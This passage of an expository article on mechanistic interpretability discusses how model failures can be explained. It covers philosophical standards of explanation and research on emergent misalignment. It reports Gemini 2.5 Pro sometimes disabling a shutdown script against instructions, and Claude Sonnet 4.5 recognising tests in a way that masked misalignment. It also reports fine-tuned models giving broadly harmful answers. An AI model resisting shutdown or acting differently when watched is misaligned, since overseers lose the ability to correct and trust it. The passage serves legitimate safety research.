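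| Reasoning mistakes by Llama 3.1 8B (wrong) | One latent in each of two mistakes | Causes of the other mistakes | Not known | Changing the latent corrected both answers | Which arithmetic steps are wrong (AUROC 0.92) |
| Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B (mostly correct) | Neurons that follow approximate rules | Why particular answers are wrong | Distributed | Copying neuron values from a successful run corrected most mistakes | Which problems suffer when a rule is removed |
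| Readable neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (no failure studied) | Descriptions of individual neurons | Attention and weak activations | Undecoded | Predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage | Which texts activate a neuron |

Only the work on Qwen3's benchmark mistakes and Llama's reasoning mistakes started from wrong outputs, and in both cases nobody knows why so much remains unexplained. For arithmetic, "distributed" describes how Llama reaches its answers in general, and nobody has shown that a particular wrong sum has a distributed cause.

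Correct behaviour may be easier to trace because researchers can average over thousands of prompts that the model handles in the same way. Mistakes on the same task can each have a different cause, and averaging over the mistakes may hide all the causes.

### What philosophers require of an explanation

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and its attribution graph traces the answer mostly to error nodes in layer 12. Replacing those error vectors with ones from a similar, successful prompt corrects the answer. Philosophers of science would disagree about whether this experiment explains the failure. They developed their positions mainly for biology and neuroscience, where researchers also try to explain a system's behaviour by studying its parts.

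Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. He calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. Words such as "encode" or "process" often conceal these gaps because they name a task without identifying what performs it. An error node is also a gap, but it is clearly marked.

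David Kaplan and Craver make the requirement stricter in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts or features of the real mechanism, and the links between them must correspond to causal relations. Accurate predictions are not enough. An error vector does badly by this standard because it depends on the dictionary as well as the language model. The experiment on layer 12 would therefore show where to look for a mechanism without describing one.

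In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar standard to neural networks. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing causal-mechanistic explanations that refer to real structure in the model and that experiments could prove false. They also argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, the error vectors in layer 12 may hold part of an explanation that no one has extracted yet.

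In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition and localisation as research strategies. Decomposition divides a system's activity into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part. Both strategies work best when the parts interact only weakly, and both can fail when a part's contribution depends heavily on all the others.

One example is the nineteenth-century dispute about whether brain functions have specific locations. In the 1820s, Pierre Flourens removed portions of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebral hemispheres work as a whole. In 1870, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig stimulated different areas of dogs' brains and produced different movements. Their better method revealed locations that Flourens had failed to find. Similarly, a graph full of error nodes is weak evidence that a failure's cause has no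 location, and is a reason to try another dictionary or the model's own neurons.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if we intervened on certain conditions. It need not describe parts. An intervention on a factor must affect the outcome only through that factor. By this standard, the swap in layer 12 explains something, provided it also works on other prompts. Setting the error vectors to zero would be less convincing, because unrealistic activations could disturb the later layers in other ways.

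The explanation would still be shallow. Woodward argues that one relation can explain more than another if it holds under a wider range of changes. With a labelled latent, a researcher can vary one property at a time, such as whether a subject is plural. An error vector mixes unknown properties, so a researcher can only replace it whole and can answer very few questions about what would have happened otherwise.

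Other philosophers think that a system's overall structure can explain its behaviour. In *Topological Explanations and Robustness in Biological Sciences* (2010), Philippe Huneman discusses networks in which a few nodes have many connections and most have few. Such a network usually stays connected when it loses nodes at random, because most of the lost nodes have few connections. The pattern of connections explains this robustness, whatever the individual nodes are.

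In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2013), Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argue that some biological systems can't be decomposed in the way mechanistic explanation requires, and that properties of the whole network or the equations for its behaviour over time explain them instead. A failure traced to error nodes could have this kind of explanation. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a property of the whole network that predicts the failure, then show that changing this property corrects the model. Their inability to interpret the error nodes isn't evidence that the failure has such an explanation.

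The graph of Haiku's scrambled request doesn't explain the refusal under any of these positions, because nobody has changed the error vectors on that prompt or identified an overall property that accounts for the refusal.

### Four questions for an account of a failure

Researchers don't have to settle the philosophical dispute to judge an account. They can ask four questions that draw on it:

1. Does the account predict new failures?
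2. Does changing the named factor change the outcome?
3. Does the account show why the model produced this output and not the alternative?
4. How much of the effect does it cover?

An account of a failure can be useful for answering one question about it but not another. For example, the length of an answer may predict mistakes without explaining them, and an intervention could correct one answer but make the next one worse.

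The question about the alternative matters because a factor can support "Paris" without making the model prefer it to "Rome", if it raises both logits by the same amount.

For a single failure, coverage is the share of the logit difference that the factor supplies. If the wrong token leads by 5 and a latent supplies 2 of that, the latent covers 40%, and removing it leaves the answer wrong unless other parts also change. Across many failures, coverage is the share of them that the factor accounts for. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed Llama's attention, the net gain was equivalent to about 12% of the model's original failures.

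The account of "short" does well on all four questions, though it explains a correct answer rather than a failure. One latent had by far the largest effect, and its component along the S direction explains why the model favoured S over other letters. The account also predicts similar gaps for other words, which Chanin and colleagues found. It explains why a search based on the S latent would miss "short", but not why a model would misspell a word.

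Changing the error nodes in the agreement circuit changes the verb, and these nodes account for a large part of the effect. But the circuit works on only about half of the clear-cut prompts, and nobody knows how to predict which half. Woodward could accept this as a limited explanation, whereas Craver would probably call it a sketch.

The graph classifier for Llama's reasoning predicts new arithmetic mistakes, which neither of the other accounts does. However, nobody has tested whether changing the graph properties it uses improves Llama's answers, and it does not show why Llama chose one step over another. Apart from the two mistakes that Zhao and colleagues corrected, it does not explain the mistakes it predicts.

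### Emergent misalignment

A failure that appears across many topics may not need a distributed cause. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task begins to misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

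Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.

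The researchers tested these latents by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the others were active on sarcasm.

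Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, along with their other habits. A few internal changes can therefore affect answers on many subjects.

The toxic persona latent also has some predictive value. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Developers can therefore use the latent to detect a problem in a dataset before ordinary tests do, but a rise in its activity does not mean that the model already misbehaves.

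Steering alone is limited evidence of a cause, because steering a model strongly towards polite, cautious answers could suppress misbehaviour whatever had produced it. Wang and colleagues also tested the latents on the same prompts they had used to select them. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which the sarcasm latent could produce. No single latent matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

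Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide a stronger test. They found relevant latents in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one set of prompts and measured misalignment on another. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever training pushed one of these latents in the direction associated with misalignment. For a latent whose activity normally rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

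where z is the latent's current activation and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2 and training raises z to 5, the penalty is 9, but if z falls to 1, there is no penalty. The researchers used the reverse rule for latents whose activity falls with misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified latents using bad financial advice, then blocked them while fine-tuning the model on six kinds of harmful data. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The same latents therefore helped to produce misalignment from different training data. After prolonged fine-tuning, however, misalignment returned despite the blocking, and the researchers found evidence that the model may have developed other routes to the same behaviour.

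Nadaf separates how the behaviour forms from how the model later expresses it. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. He used the differences in the model's activations to identify a small subspace related to character. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

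When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The structure may be necessary for the behaviour to form without being the only route through which it later appears, though Nadaf notes that the later intervention may simply have been weaker. The successful intervention during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn, so the model may have lost the ability to play a reckless adviser at all. These results come from one model and a single-author preprint.

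The results for attention heads are similar. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice. They scored 368 heads in each copy by how much each head moved the activations in a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

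| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads account for much of the behaviour, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained in the medical copy. The test also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir credit Soligo and colleagues with earlier finding similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and using directions from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another.

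These studies show that a few shared components can control a widespread failure, though other components can change too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found no obvious connection to alignment in the majority of the 200 latents that changed most. But the same meaningful groups recurred in every model. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathy became less active.

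The claim that misalignment can be reversed quickly has also become less secure. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on good examples almost eliminated it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a similarly rapid recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that researchers should control for length before they attribute a quick recovery to a change in character.

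The account of emergent misalignment does best on whether changing the factors it names changes the outcome. It explains less fully why fine-tuning produces broad misbehaviour instead of only the narrow behaviour being trained. Strengthening a bad character would help a model imitate bad advice, but so would learning to give bad advice on only one subject. Soligo and colleagues have since argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that models acquire the broad behaviour more easily than the narrow one. This could answer the question if researchers can also explain why the broad behaviour is easier to acquire.

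Mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, and has done less to explain why those mechanisms form. Emergent misalignment is a convenient case for studying this question because researchers can compare the model before and after a short period of training. For most benchmark mistakes, they have no earlier version that answered correctly.

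### Whether to aim for a complete account

The results on emergent misalignment bear on a wider dispute about how much of a model researchers should try to explain. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that complete mechanistic accounts are the wrong goal. They compare language models to other complex systems such as the weather, which scientists predict without following every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an account short enough for a person to understand would have to omit almost everything. They think it would lose the unusual cases in particular, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

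They also describe the field's returns so far as close to nonexistent, and give Google DeepMind's poor results with SAEs on harmful requests as one example. They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing them to individual parts.

The argument about compression is strongest against complete accounts of whole models. A single failure may have a short explanation even if the model does not, as the work on emergent misalignment suggests. The argument about unusual cases applies more directly to individual failures, since the scrambled request showed how little a dictionary may explain on rare text. The SAE study by Wang and colleagues, which appeared a month after the essay, partly answers the charge that this research has produced no returns. But much of the study's practical benefit comes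 from steering along a few directions, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts partial accounts if they help with a practical problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for a real safety problem, and tries simple methods first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda about his work, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

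In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared not to accept shutdown. It was solving maths problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini always complied.

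This account does well on three of the four questions without any analysis of activations. Changing the instructions changed the outcome, the conflict explains why the model resisted instead of complying, and the correction worked every time. A graph full of error nodes would not have made the account less convincing. The method did depend on Gemini's written reasoning being a useful guide to its behaviour.

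The team also cites a case in which internal methods were necessary. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simpler ways of finding a direction.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour, especially if a model is hiding its aims. He also expects researchers who know why a method works to be better at telling when it will stop working on future models.

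Gao sees evidence of progress in the circuits from weight-sparse models. Some of these circuits use only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas an earlier circuit for a similarly simple task contained more than two dozen whole attention heads. He admits the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret. He also says every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests. He takes this as a reason to work towards stricter tests, though a sceptic could see it as evidence that the goal is out of reach.

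*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the dispute persists because the field has no agreed definition of success. The right standard for an account of a particular failure depends partly on how someone wants to use it. A developer who needs to correct a known mistake can use an intervention that works reliably, even if nobody can interpret the activations it changes. Someone who wants to rule out the same mistake under untested conditions needs to know much more about what the account leaves out.

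A commenter on Gao's post thinks even this second aim may be unattainable. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure in the model undermines the answer. Self-repair makes that difficult in practice, because parts that seemed irrelevant can become important when others change. A circuit might account for 95% of an effect on every prompt researchers have tried, but the remaining 5% could still determine the model's output on a new prompt.
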